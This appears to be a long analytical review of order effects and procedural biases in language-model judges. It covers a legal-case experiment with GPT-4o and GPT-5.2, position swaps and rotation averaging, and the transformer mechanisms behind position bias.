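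Together, the two biases raised GPT-4o's average rating from 3.54 under the procedure most favourable to the defendant to 6.04 under the least favourable, though the evidence was identical. For GPT-5.2, the gap was only 0.6 points.

The researchers repeated the baseline trials at a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, and compared the average ratings for all 24 combinations of case, order and rating condition. The correlation between the two temperatures was 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2, which they took as evidence that randomness was not driving the biases. That is reasonable for GPT-4o, because a rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests the correlation would have been only about 0.9 if both biases had vanished at the lower temperature. But the check is almost uninformative for GPT-5.2, because the correlation would be about 0.99 even if the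 biases had disappeared. Its average ratings vary mainly because some defendants look much guiltier than others, and the biases are small by comparison.

### What the three prompts changed

Of the three alternative prompts, "legal expert" gave the model an expert role and stressed impartiality, fairness and accuracy. The "meticulous" prompt asked it to deliberate carefully, and the "justify" prompt asked it to be ready to justify its rating from the case. Only the system prompt changed, not the cases or the question.

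The table shows how each bias changed from the baseline prompt. A negative number means a smaller bias. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the prompt made no difference.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, change in order effect | GPT-5.2, change in order effect | GPT-5.2, change in effect of interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (p = 0.075) | +0.03 (p = 0.62) | +0.16 (p = 0.018) |
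| Meticulous | −0.32 (p = 0.003) | +0.07 (p = 0.28) | −0.06 (p = 0.36) |
| Justify | −0.16 (p = 0.12) | +0.39 (p < 0.0001) | +0.23 (p < 0.001) |

For GPT-4o, only the "meticulous" prompt significantly reduced the order effect. No prompt had a detectable effect on the model's measurement bias. The overall test for a difference between prompts gave p = 0.30, so the researchers did not compare them one by one. Even if they had, with comparisons as precise as those for the order effect (a standard error of about 0.11), they could easily have missed a 0.2-point reduction in a bias of about one point.

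No prompt significantly reduced either bias in GPT-5.2. The "justify" prompt increased both, and the "legal expert" prompt increased the effect of the interim rating. Both models still showed a significant order effect under every prompt.

In the raw baseline means, GPT-4o's order effect was about 1.5 points, so a reduction of 0.32 removes about a fifth of it and leaves 1.2. GPT-5.2's was about 0.4, so an increase of 0.39 roughly doubles it. These proportions combine unadjusted means with the changes in the table, which come from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. Chance gave each condition a slightly different mix of cases, which adds a standard error of nearly 0.2 points to each raw order effect. That matters little for GPT-4o, but it makes the doubling for GPT-5.2 a loose estimate. The increase itself is well established, at almost six standard errors.

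By the same rough estimate, the interim rating raised GPT-5.2's final rating by about 0.15 points on average under the baseline prompt. The "legal expert" prompt would increase this effect to about 0.3 points and the "justify" prompt to nearly 0.4, both well below GPT-4o's baseline of about one point.

Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 reduced the order effect by about 1.1 points, more than three times as much as the best prompt did. However, GPT-5.2's training data may have included the cases. Wojciechowski and colleagues published the full case texts and the human order effect for each in 2025, and OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025.

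All three prompts may have helped GPT-4o slightly, by 0.22 points on average, since all three estimates are negative. The gap between "meticulous" and "legal expert" is only 0.13 points, little more than one standard error, which is too small to conclude that "meticulous" is the best of the three.

The difference between the two models is much clearer. "Justify" changed the order effect by −0.16 in GPT-4o and +0.39 in GPT-5.2, a gap of more than four standard errors. For "meticulous", the gap is about three standard errors. A developer who had tested "justify" on GPT-4o would have found it harmless or mildly helpful, but keeping it after upgrading to GPT-5.2 could have doubled the order effect.

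### Would a real legal expert be less biased?

Bessis and colleagues chose the "legal expert" prompt on the assumption that a legal professional might be less prone to some biases. The human experiment supports this only weakly. On the ten-point scale, the order effect was about 1.9 points for lay people, 1.3 for judges, 1.1 for prosecutors and 0.7 for attorneys, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.073). With only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, Wojciechowski and colleagues could not determine whether legal training reduces the effect.

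Even if assigning an expert role had a real benefit, it would not remove the order effect. If GPT-5.2 imitated a Polish judge perfectly, it would also imitate the judge's order effect, which is about three times as large as GPT-5.2's under the baseline prompt. An expert role can help only if the model behaves like an ideal expert rather than a real one. The prompt's emphasis on impartiality was presumably meant to achieve this, but the prompt left GPT-5.2's order effect almost unchanged.

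### A bias that may have changed form

In GPT-5.2, the "meticulous" prompt changed the average effect of the interim rating by only −0.06. But when Bessis and colleagues plotted the two orders separately, the interim rating now lowered the final rating when the exonerating part came last and raised it when the incriminating part came last. These opposite shifts resemble the human pattern and largely cancel in the average.

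The evidence that the prompt caused this is weak. The test of whether the pattern differed between prompts gave p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. GPT-5.2 already leaned slightly in this direction under the baseline prompt, with shifts of −0.04 and +0.33.

The prompts also changed how guilty both models judged the defendants to be overall. A prompt added to reduce bias could therefore also change how many defendants fall above a fixed cut-off, although this overall shift is not a procedural bias.

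### Asking for deliberation without leaving room for it

The question at the end of each case hindered all three prompts. It told the model to answer with a number from 1 to 10 and added, "Do not put any text before or after your rating."

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens and does roughly the same amount of computation for each one. When it writes out its reasoning before answering, it does more computation, and it can use each step in the next and go back to evidence it has neglected. It can't do this when its entire output is a single number.

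Built-in reasoning would avoid the problem, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the model's reasoning level is set to "none" by default. Bessis and colleagues changed only the temperature from its default, including for GPT-5.2. Changing the temperature at any other reasoning level produces an error, so the model almost certainly gave its ratings without internal reasoning. GPT-4o has no such reasoning mode.

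For this setting, OpenAI recommends encouraging the model to think or outline its steps first, as in a sample prompt that begins, "Think carefully and outline your steps before answering." The "meticulous" prompt follows the first half of this advice, but the answer format rules out the second. OpenAI's older advice had the same two parts. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* lists the expert role among the tactics, along with giving the model "time to think", which it explains as asking for a chain of thought before the response.

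The experiment therefore shows the effect of asking for careful reasoning when the model cannot write any down. This is realistic for a developer who wants only a score, but it does not test deliberation. The same applies to "justify", which asked the model to be ready to defend its rating, because the model never had to write a justification.

Because the prompts could not add any reasoning, their effects must come from how the extra words changed the model's processing of the case. This makes the increase under "justify" less surprising. Prompting a model to cite specific details may lead it to give more weight to details that are easy to cite, and for GPT-5.2 these may be the most recent ones. The experiment cannot test this explanation, and Bessis and colleagues do not propose a mechanism.

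### How far the result reaches

None of the three prompts mentioned order or interim ratings. A supporter of prompting can fairly object that Bessis and colleagues tested neither a bias warning nor an instruction to ignore order. They also deliberately left out chain-of-thought prompting, because a model that reasons in writing after the first part of a case may reach a verdict there. That would blur the difference between trials with and without an interim rating.

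They conclude only that these particular strategies did not reliably eliminate the models' sensitivity to procedure in this task, and write that the results leave open whether prompt engineering can reduce bias in general. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that any sensible instruction to be careful and fair will be enough, but it provides little evidence about whether a more specific instruction would work.

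Specific instructions can also change a bias in unintended ways. The technology news site DIGIT describes a test in which a prompt meant to reduce position bias made a model favour the second option even more. In another test, the same instruction made the model pick the first option far less often. This account is second-hand, but it fits an earlier result in which GPT-4 favoured the second answer more when Sumita and colleagues included a reminder about order bias.

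The 720 trials per prompt make the small number of cases look like less of a limitation than it is. The trials repeat the same six cases, so the standard errors measure how much the averages would vary if the same model read those cases again, but not how much a prompt's effect varies from case to case. In the human experiment, order moved the average rating by 2.6 points in the amphetamine case but made no difference in a case about a stolen phone, where the two parts disagreed mainly about whether the thief had an accomplice.

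If the effect of "meticulous" on GPT-4o's order effect varied between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average over six cases would have a standard error of at least 0.5/√6, or about 0.2, and chance could explain a reduction of 0.32. The result would still hold for these six cases, but a court or company with different cases could not rely on it. Wojciechowski and colleagues also chose the cases to make the two biases plausible, and they present their results as proof that the biases exist rather than as an estimate of their usual size.

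Some cases also contain clues about the order of events. In one, a teenager tells police that he bought cannabis from Jakub P. and later, when "questioned again", withdraws the accusation. This wording makes the sequence clear even when the retraction is presented first, so a careful reader should reach the same verdict in both orders. A model that treats the last passage as the most recent event would wrongly conclude that the accusation replaced the retraction. A sentence explaining that the parts may not be in chronological order might correct this error, but none of the three prompts included one.

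The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The table of changes contains nine, which Bessis and colleagues ran after finding that the prompts differed overall. If no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the nine would fall below p = 0.05. A strict correction divides the threshold by nine, which gives about 0.006. The reduction under "meticulous" in GPT-4o and both increases under "justify" in GPT-5.2 meet this threshold, but the increase under "legal expert" (p = 0.018) does not.

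Both models come from one company, OpenAI, which has since replaced them and now writes its guidance for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the effect of "justify" reversed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, there is little basis for predicting what any of the three prompts would do to a newer model. Bessis and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone with access to a current model could repeat the experiment and add the missing instruction about order.

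## The case for changing the procedure instead of the wording

A prompt against order bias relies on the model to disregard something it has already read. On the third view of prompting, the person running the evaluation should instead design the procedure so that order cannot decide the result. This requires no access to the model's internals, unlike changing its attention mechanism, and works even if the model ignores every instruction about order.

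Early failures of prompting encouraged this view. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a popular prompt that told the judge not to let the order of two answers affect its judgment. GPT-4 compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to 80 questions, and reversing the order changed its result on 37 of them. However, the prompt's format put the instruction at a disadvantage, because it asked for the scores first and attached the instruction to the explanation that followed, when the model could no longer revise its scores.

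In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 that the order of the options was random and that it should consider them fairly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four answer positions rose from 5.5 points to 6.1. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced it only to 4.5. They concluded that simple prompt engineering cannot fix the bias, but that is a broad claim to base on one model from 2023.

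### Judging each pair twice

The best-known procedure is the position swap. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) have the judge compare two answers twice, reversing their order the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. If the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie.

Suppose a judge scores the content of answer A at 7 points and that of answer B at 6.5, but adds a point to whichever comes first. A wins 8 to 6.5 when it comes first, but B wins 7.5 to 7 when the order is swapped. The verdicts conflict, so the rule gives a tie.

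Now suppose the judge scores B's content higher, 7 to 6.5. A still wins when it comes first (7.5 to 7), and B still wins when it comes first (8 to 6.5). The verdicts are the same as before, although the content ranking is reversed. Swapping the answers therefore shows that the verdict depends on order, but not which verdict is right.

Scores keep more information than verdicts. In the first case, A averages 7.5 over the two orders and B averages 7, because each gets the extra point once. Wang and colleagues combine the two orders this way. But averaging recovers only the judge's rating of the content, which may still be wrong.

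Some of the benefit of judging twice could come simply from having more judgments. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing six evaluations in one order with three in each order. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 60.9% of questions with the first method and 62.5% with the second. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. With 80 questions, the gains are about one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT, which is weak evidence that balancing the orders helps more than repetition.

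A swap has a clear advantage over a bias warning because it treats both directions of bias alike, so nobody needs to know which way the judge leans. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports how three models judged pairs of summaries in both orders. Order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Order affected 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's comparisons, and that model leaned the same way much less strongly, by 68 to 38. A warning against favouring the first answer would not help Claude Haiku 4.5, because it leans towards the second.

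*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which recommends a fixed protocol over ad-hoc prompting, gives human review as an alternative to declaring a tie when verdicts conflict. Wang and colleagues tried this with the 16 questions on which GPT-4's repeated verdicts varied most. Agreement with the human majority rose from 50 of the 80 questions to 59. Because the human majority verdict was also the standard of correctness, all 16 reviewed questions automatically counted as right, so GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of them, compared with 21 of the other 64. Unstable verdicts seem to identify the cases that need review, although with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

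### Random order

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues also suggest judging each pair only once, in a random order, which they say can be effective at a large scale.

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of comparisons and judges the rest on content, where system A is better 60% of the time. A wins 72% of comparisons if its answers always come first (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) and 42% if they always come second. If the order is random, A wins 57% on average. Random order favors neither system, but it leaves A's win rate slightly closer to 50% than the true 60%.

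With a position swap and the same judge, A wins 42% of comparisons, B wins 28%, and 30% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win brings A to 57% again. The swap requires twice as many judgments per pair, but unlike random order, it identifies the comparisons that order decided. Random order is acceptable for ranking two chatbots over thousands of questions, but not for judging one defendant or job applicant, whose result would depend on a coin toss.

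### Questions with more than two options

Two calls to the model cover every possible order of two answers, but n options have n! orders, which means 24 for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes the usual smaller sets: the original order and its reverse; the n rotations, in which each option moves along one place and the last returns to the start; and a random sample of orders.

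Rotation puts every option in every slot exactly once, so a simple preference for one slot cancels out. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, the model answered "A" in all four rotations, so it was right once. But it gave the correct option, flashlights and batteries, an average probability of 0.38 across the rotations, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up, so averaging produced the right answer.

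Across 1,200 questions, averaging the four rotations raised the uncompressed model's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and the larger Qwen3-1.7B's from 67.4% to 71.2%. Most of each gain came from adding a second call with a different order, which raised accuracy by 3.5 and 3.2 points respectively.

Some order effects remained. When Khan and colleagues also averaged the four rotations of the reversed list, the two averages still gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, down from 42% and 28% for single orders. One possible reason is that rotation mostly keeps neighbours together. Option 2 comes straight after option 1 in three of the four rotations, so any effect of reading them in that sequence does not cancel out.

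Using every order avoids this problem. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models that accept audio on four sets of questions. They took a majority vote over the four rotations and then over all 24 orders. The rotations raised accuracy for every model on every question set, and using every order raised it further in 22 of those 24 cases. On one set, Phi-4-Multimodal went from 43.2% to 48.6% with the rotations and 51.5% with every order, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 64.5% to 66.6% and then 68.0%. Using every order took six times as many calls as the rotations, and for Gemini it added 1.4 points.

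Chujie Zheng and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of the extra calls. Their method, PriDe, runs rotations on a small share of the questions to estimate how strongly the model favours each slot. It then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by those estimates. Suppose a model favours the first of two slots by 70% to 30%, and gives the answers in those slots probabilities of 60% and 40%. Dividing gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for the first answer and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for the second, so PriDe chooses the second. With four options and 5% of questions used for the estimate, PriDe averages 1.15 calls per question (0.05 × 4 + 0.95). However, it needs the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 did not supply them, so the researchers approximated them by sampling 100 answers.

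These methods change different aspects of the bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates how often a model's answer changes with the order from how strongly the changing answers favour particular positions. Across 41 open models, PriDe reduced the preference for particular positions but left the number of changing answers almost the same. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the changing answers.

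Reversing the options also misses some position biases. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C, so a model that favours both ends of the list will favour the same two options in both orders.

Ok and colleagues also show that a stable answer can still be wrong. Combining each order with its reverse raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but the share of questions that the model got wrong in every order also rose, by 6.2 points, as many answers that had varied became consistently wrong.

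### Ranking a long list

Position also matters when a model ranks a whole list, such as films a user might like. *Found in the Middle* (2023) extends averaging to this task. The model ranks several shuffled versions of the list, and the final result is the ranking closest to all of them.

Bito, Ren and He (2025) change the task itself in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*. Their method, RISE, asks the model for only the best item, moves that item to the final ranking and repeats the question with the shorter list. They tested it with Llama 3.3 70B by comparing the ranking from each list with the ranking from the same list reversed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

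For lists of 30 films, tau was 0.47 when the model ranked everything at once and 0.69 with RISE. This means the share of film pairs that came out in the same order both times rose from about 74% to 85%. Combining three shuffled rankings raised tau to only 0.48. It had a larger effect on the similarity between results from different shuffles, which was 0.51 for a single ranking, 0.68 for the combined rankings and 0.78 for RISE.

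RISE makes each choice simpler, but it does not cancel a preference for the top of the list, since the model still chooses from an ordered list each time. On lists of 20 films, asking for five items at a time instead of one reduced tau from 0.72 to 0.61, not far above the 0.55 for ranking them all at once. Asking for one item at a time requires a call for nearly every item.

The gain in stability did not always bring better recommendations. Bito and colleagues measured the share of a user's three favourite items that reached the top five. RISE raised this share from 0.43 to 0.50 with 30 films but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.44 with 30 books.

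Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, found similarly mixed results when combining rankings from several orders. The aim was to divide prominence between popular and less popular items in proportion to their relevance. Combining the rankings brought them closer to that target on a film dataset but further from it on a dataset of short videos. Disagreement between orders shows that a ranking is unstable, but not which changes would bring it closer to the target.

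### Prompts and procedures on the same judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) directly compared changes in wording with changes in procedure, using five judges from 2024 and 2025. The wording changes were a rubric, which has the judge score five criteria before giving its verdict, and chain-of-thought prompting. The procedural changes were a position swap, which runs the judge on both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree, and an ensemble, which takes the majority verdict of three runs at different temperatures. A combined method put the rubric and chain-of-thought instructions into one prompt and ran it in both orders. The main results omit the ensemble.

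The judges assessed 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench that people had also judged, and about 200 pairs from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the reference label, for MT-Bench / LLMBar.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Chain-of-thought | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
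| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .660 / .835 | .660 / .840 | .662 / .835 | .667 / .760 | .655 / .765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .580 / .740 | .600 / .740 | .652 / .870 | .588 / .700 | .695 / .780 |
| GPT-4o | .650 / .734 | .640 / .719 | .654 / .764 | .665 / .623 | .657 / .653 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .650 / .665 | .672 / .585 | .660 / .705 | .680 / .600 | .695 / .535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .635 / .800 | .655 / .820 | .655 / .830 | .682 / .785 | .710 / .810 |

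On MT-Bench, the combined method did best for three judges, raising agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama. No method made a significant difference for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, although the study could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 4 to 5 points.

Soumik's paper is inconsistent about how many gains survive a correction for the 20 comparisons. The abstract lists three, which are the combined method for Claude and Gemini Flash and chain-of-thought for Claude. The discussion lists only the two from the combined method. The counts probably differ because the paper uses two statistical tests. To survive the correction, the third-smallest p-value must be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. Claude's gain from chain-of-thought passes in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in McNemar's test (p = 0.004).

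The source of the gains also differs between judges. Claude gained 7 points from chain-of-thought alone and less than 1 from the swap alone, whereas Gemini Flash gained 2 points from chain-of-thought alone and 4.7 from the swap alone. Soumik did not run the combined prompt in a single order, so exactly how much the swap added to it is unknown.

On LLMBar, the swap lowered agreement for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The scoring made a drop almost inevitable. Apart from small random differences between runs, the rule can only keep the judge's first verdict or replace it with a tie, which is never the right answer on LLMBar. GPT-4o's drop from .734 to .623 means that in about 11% of pairs it had picked the better answer in one order and then lost the point by contradicting itself in the other.

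The judges had not become worse at telling good answers from bad. If a tie earned half a point, a judge that always picked a winner would get the same score with the swap as it averaged over the two orders without it. But a user who needs a definite verdict on every pair loses something, because the swap discards correct verdicts along with lucky ones.

On MT-Bench, by contrast, people called 24% of the pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3% to 4% ties under the plain prompt. A swap can therefore correct a wrong verdict by changing it to a tie. With Gemini Flash, 31 verdicts became correct and 12 became incorrect. If the new ties had fallen on random pairs, more verdicts would have become incorrect than correct, because the judge was already right 63.5% of the time. Its contradictions were mostly on pairs that people also found hard to choose between.

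Soumik nevertheless describes position bias as negligible in these models, based on a test with 50 pairs of identical answers in which no judge favored either slot by more than 0.04. Soumik distinguishes this preference for a slot from position sensitivity, meaning verdicts that change when the order does. GPT-4o, for example, had almost no slot preference on identical answers, but the swap raised its share of ties on MT-Bench from 4% to 21%.

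Identical answers are a poor test of position bias because they are easy to recognize as the same. In a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, the judges always called identical answers a tie, but GPT-4 was consistent on only 65% of pairs that were merely similar. Forcing a choice also exposes the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to name a winner chose the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs.

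### How much the ties matter

A swap rule would turn all of those pairs into ties. *JudgeLM* (2023) criticises this as a compromise that doubles the time without making the judge more reliable. It proposes training the judge on examples in both orders instead.

For rankings, the loss may be small. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six models compared 200 school texts for ease of reading, with each pair shown in both orders. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, picked the same text both times in 22% of pairs. The figure was 9% for the quarter of pairs that teachers had rated closest and 46% for the quarter they had rated furthest apart. Yet when the results from both orders were combined, its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. The correlation was 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

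Each text's place in such a ranking depends on many comparisons, so a tie between two similar texts does little harm. But if the task is to choose between two finalists for a job, a tie is a failure.

### Using a better prompt with a swap

Defenders of prompting can reply that the two approaches work best together. Soumik argues that a stronger prompt makes the judge contradict itself less often, which leaves fewer ties and makes the swap more informative. For Claude, ties fell from 33% with the swap alone to 12% with the combined method.

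The published figures do not support this as a general rule. Among the other judges, ties rose slightly for Gemini Pro (14% to 16%), Gemini Flash (13% to 16%) and Llama (17% to 20%), and stayed at 21% for GPT-4o. Even Claude's drop may have another cause, because Claude often declared ties without any swap. Under the plain prompt, it declared 98 ties in 400 pairs, and the swap added 33, for a total of 131. Chain-of-thought alone cut Claude's own ties from 98 to 14, and the combined method produced 50. If the combined prompt in a single order also gave about 14, the swap added about 36. The better prompt would then have made Claude more decisive but no less sensitive to order.

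The case for combining prompting with swapping is stronger when judges are measured by their agreement with people. On MT-Bench, Claude, Llama and Gemini Flash all did better with the combined method than with either prompt or the swap alone. On LLMBar, chain-of-thought without a swap was the best choice for four of the five judges, and it raised Claude's accuracy from .740 to .870. These gains show that a prompt can improve accuracy, but not that it removes order effects, because a judge can pick more right answers in one order and still change its verdict when the order is reversed.

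### Costs and limits of reordering

A swap doubles the number of calls but need not be expensive. Soumik estimates that the combined method costs about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude, so two calls to Gemini Flash cost far less than one to Claude. Delay can matter more than price when a user is waiting. Testing every order becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many items, since even six pieces of evidence have 720 possible orders.

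Some material cannot be reordered without changing its meaning. *Amulet* (2025) examines how to judge the next reply in a conversation. Its method swaps the two candidate replies but keeps the earlier turns in order, because reversing them would put answers before questions. Any bias towards the latest turns therefore remains. A witness statement and its later retraction also have to stay in order, unless dates in the text make the sequence clear.

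Averaging over orders also doesn't remove the evaluation bias caused by asking for an interim rating. In the experiment by Bessis and colleagues, the interim rating raised GPT-4o's guilt ratings in both evidence orders, by almost a full point on average. Removing this bias would require a different change to the procedure, such as leaving out the interim question or withholding the earlier score.

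## Whether an instruction can reach the cause of order bias

Judging two answers in both orders cancels a preference for one position, whatever its cause. A prompt has to change the model's behaviour, so whether it works depends on the cause. If order bias is a learned pattern, like opening every reply with a compliment, an instruction to be fair may remove it, but the instruction may have no effect if the bias follows from the way the model processes text.

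### How order enters the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers, often several dozen. Most of the computation in a layer processes each token separately, but attention updates a token's list using information from other tokens. The model gives each of those tokens a weight, higher for those that appear more relevant, and combines their information in proportion to the weights.

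Order affects attention through causal masking and position encoding. Causal masking lets a token take in information only from itself and the tokens before it, so when a judge model reads two answers, only its representation of the second can reflect both. Position encoding gives the model information about each token's position, so that it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The most popular version, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, so how well two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them.

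In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that order can affect a transformer's output only through causal attention and rotary encoding, since the rest of the model processes a token the same way wherever it appears. When they gave a model 20 documents and a question, causal attention generally favoured the early documents and rotary encoding generally favoured the late ones.

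*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why causal attention favours early text. If each token in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the third token draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. But the second token is now half made up of the first, so in the next layer the third token takes in the first both directly and through the second. The first token's share of the third rises from 33% after one layer to 61% after two and 79% after three. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, this share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the tokens mean.

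Real models do not collapse fully onto the first token. Each layer adds its result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, so the token keeps some of its own content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this step and shows that the collapse is then no longer inevitable. In its analysis, causal attention, position encoding and the carried-over content often combine into a U-shaped bias, with the beginning and end of a text counting for more than the middle.

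Position encoding biases attention towards recent text. In a simple version, a token's weight within one layer shrinks exponentially with distance, at a rate m. Wu and colleagues calculate that after t layers, the most influential token lies about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 places after 10 layers and 190 after 20. Faster decay moves this position towards the end of the text, while more layers move it towards the beginning. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker effect.

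### What training adds

These calculations describe a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. Deeper networks favoured early items even when the match was equally likely to be in any position, so the architecture can produce a primacy effect without positional bias in the training data. The U-shape appeared only when matches in the training data were more common at the first and last positions.

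Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, put more emphasis on what a model is trained to do. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the first task tended to begin with the start of the list, while those trained on the second recalled the latest items best. The GPT-2 models showed the U-shape when trained on both tasks at once. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

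The preference for early items also depended on the model's architecture. T5, which processes its input in both directions, learned to recall whole lists without favouring the beginning. In the other models, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. The preference for early items then disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few items did not change.

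Together, the two studies suggest that models can learn recency from their data, while primacy arises when a causal model has to use a whole text. The explanation for recency fits Bessis and colleagues' suggestion that later statements in ordinary language often serve as updates. But a model can't necessarily drop a learned preference on request, because training stores it in the model's weights, which a prompt doesn't change.

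A prompt can still change what those weights do with a particular text, because attention depends on content as well as position. An instruction placed before two answers can influence how the model processes both, while one placed after them can influence only how the model uses what it has already processed. Under causal attention, neither instruction can make the representation of the first answer reflect the second.

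### Taking order out of the computation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose PINE, a method that removes the effect of order without retraining the model. The user marks the pieces whose order should not matter, such as two answers to be compared. PINE then lets the pieces attend to each other in both directions, while the tokens inside each piece still attend only to earlier ones. It also replaces the positions the pieces had in the prompt. In every layer, it computes how relevant the pieces are to one another without position encoding, then assigns closer positions to the more relevant ones. This calculation does not use the original order of the pieces, so the output is the same for all orders. The paper proves this, and the proof requires both the two-way attention and the new positions.

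One test used RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets in which a judge picks the better of two answers. On the reasoning questions, Llama-3-70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it scored 87.6% in either order.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report this as a gain of 8.7 points, because the model scored 78.9% with the answers in random order. But a random order should score about halfway between the two fixed orders, or 84%, and 78.9% is lower than the score for either one. Compared with 84%, the gain is about 3.5 points. Across all 23 datasets, the gain is close to zero, since the model scores 77.4% with PINE and averages 77.3% over the two fixed orders. PINE guarantees that a judge is consistent, but these results give only modest evidence that it makes the judge more accurate.

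The method takes about twice as long as ordinary processing for a pair of answers and eight times as long for 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised their code. It also requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a closed model through a company's interface cannot use it.

PINE shows how order reaches the verdict, but not why a model favours one end. It would remove a preference that came from training as fully as one that came from the architecture, just as anonymous marking prevents a teacher from favouring particular students whether the favouritism was learned or inborn. Anonymous marking does not show whether asking the teacher to be fair would also have worked, and PINE does not show whether an instruction would work, because the study did not test instructions.

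The RewardBench results also show that causal attention and position encoding do not determine the direction of a bias. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 strongly favoured the second slot, scoring 29.5% when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter version leaned towards the first slot, scoring 87.2% and 75.7%. Larger models usually have more layers, which would fit the prediction by Wu and colleagues, but they also differ in many other ways.

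A less drastic intervention targets a model's internal signal for position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers and help to train other models. All the reward models it tested had a position bias, with differences of 2% to 28% between answer positions. To find and remove the signal for position, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity. Removing the signal significantly reduced the bias in three models. Position can therefore be partly separable from the rest of a model's computation, but finding the signal required a probe, which a prompt cannot supply.

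### The letter or the place

In a multiple-choice question, the first option is usually labeled A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. Chujie Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two in a study of 20 models from 2023 or earlier. In one condition, they shuffled the labels so that B could label any option. In another, they removed the labels and had the model choose the text of an answer.

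The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The bias is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the model's accuracy across the answer labels, or across the answer positions when the answers had no labels.

| Labels | Bias on MMLU | Bias on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 |

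The bias moved with the letters and mostly disappeared when they were removed. The researchers conclude that a preference for certain labels causes much of the bias. Removing the labels also reduced it in most of the other models. However, three open models, including Llama-30B, still had a pronounced position bias without labels, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on both tests. Removing the labels also meant that the model had to choose a whole answer instead of a single letter, so the letters may not account for the entire drop.

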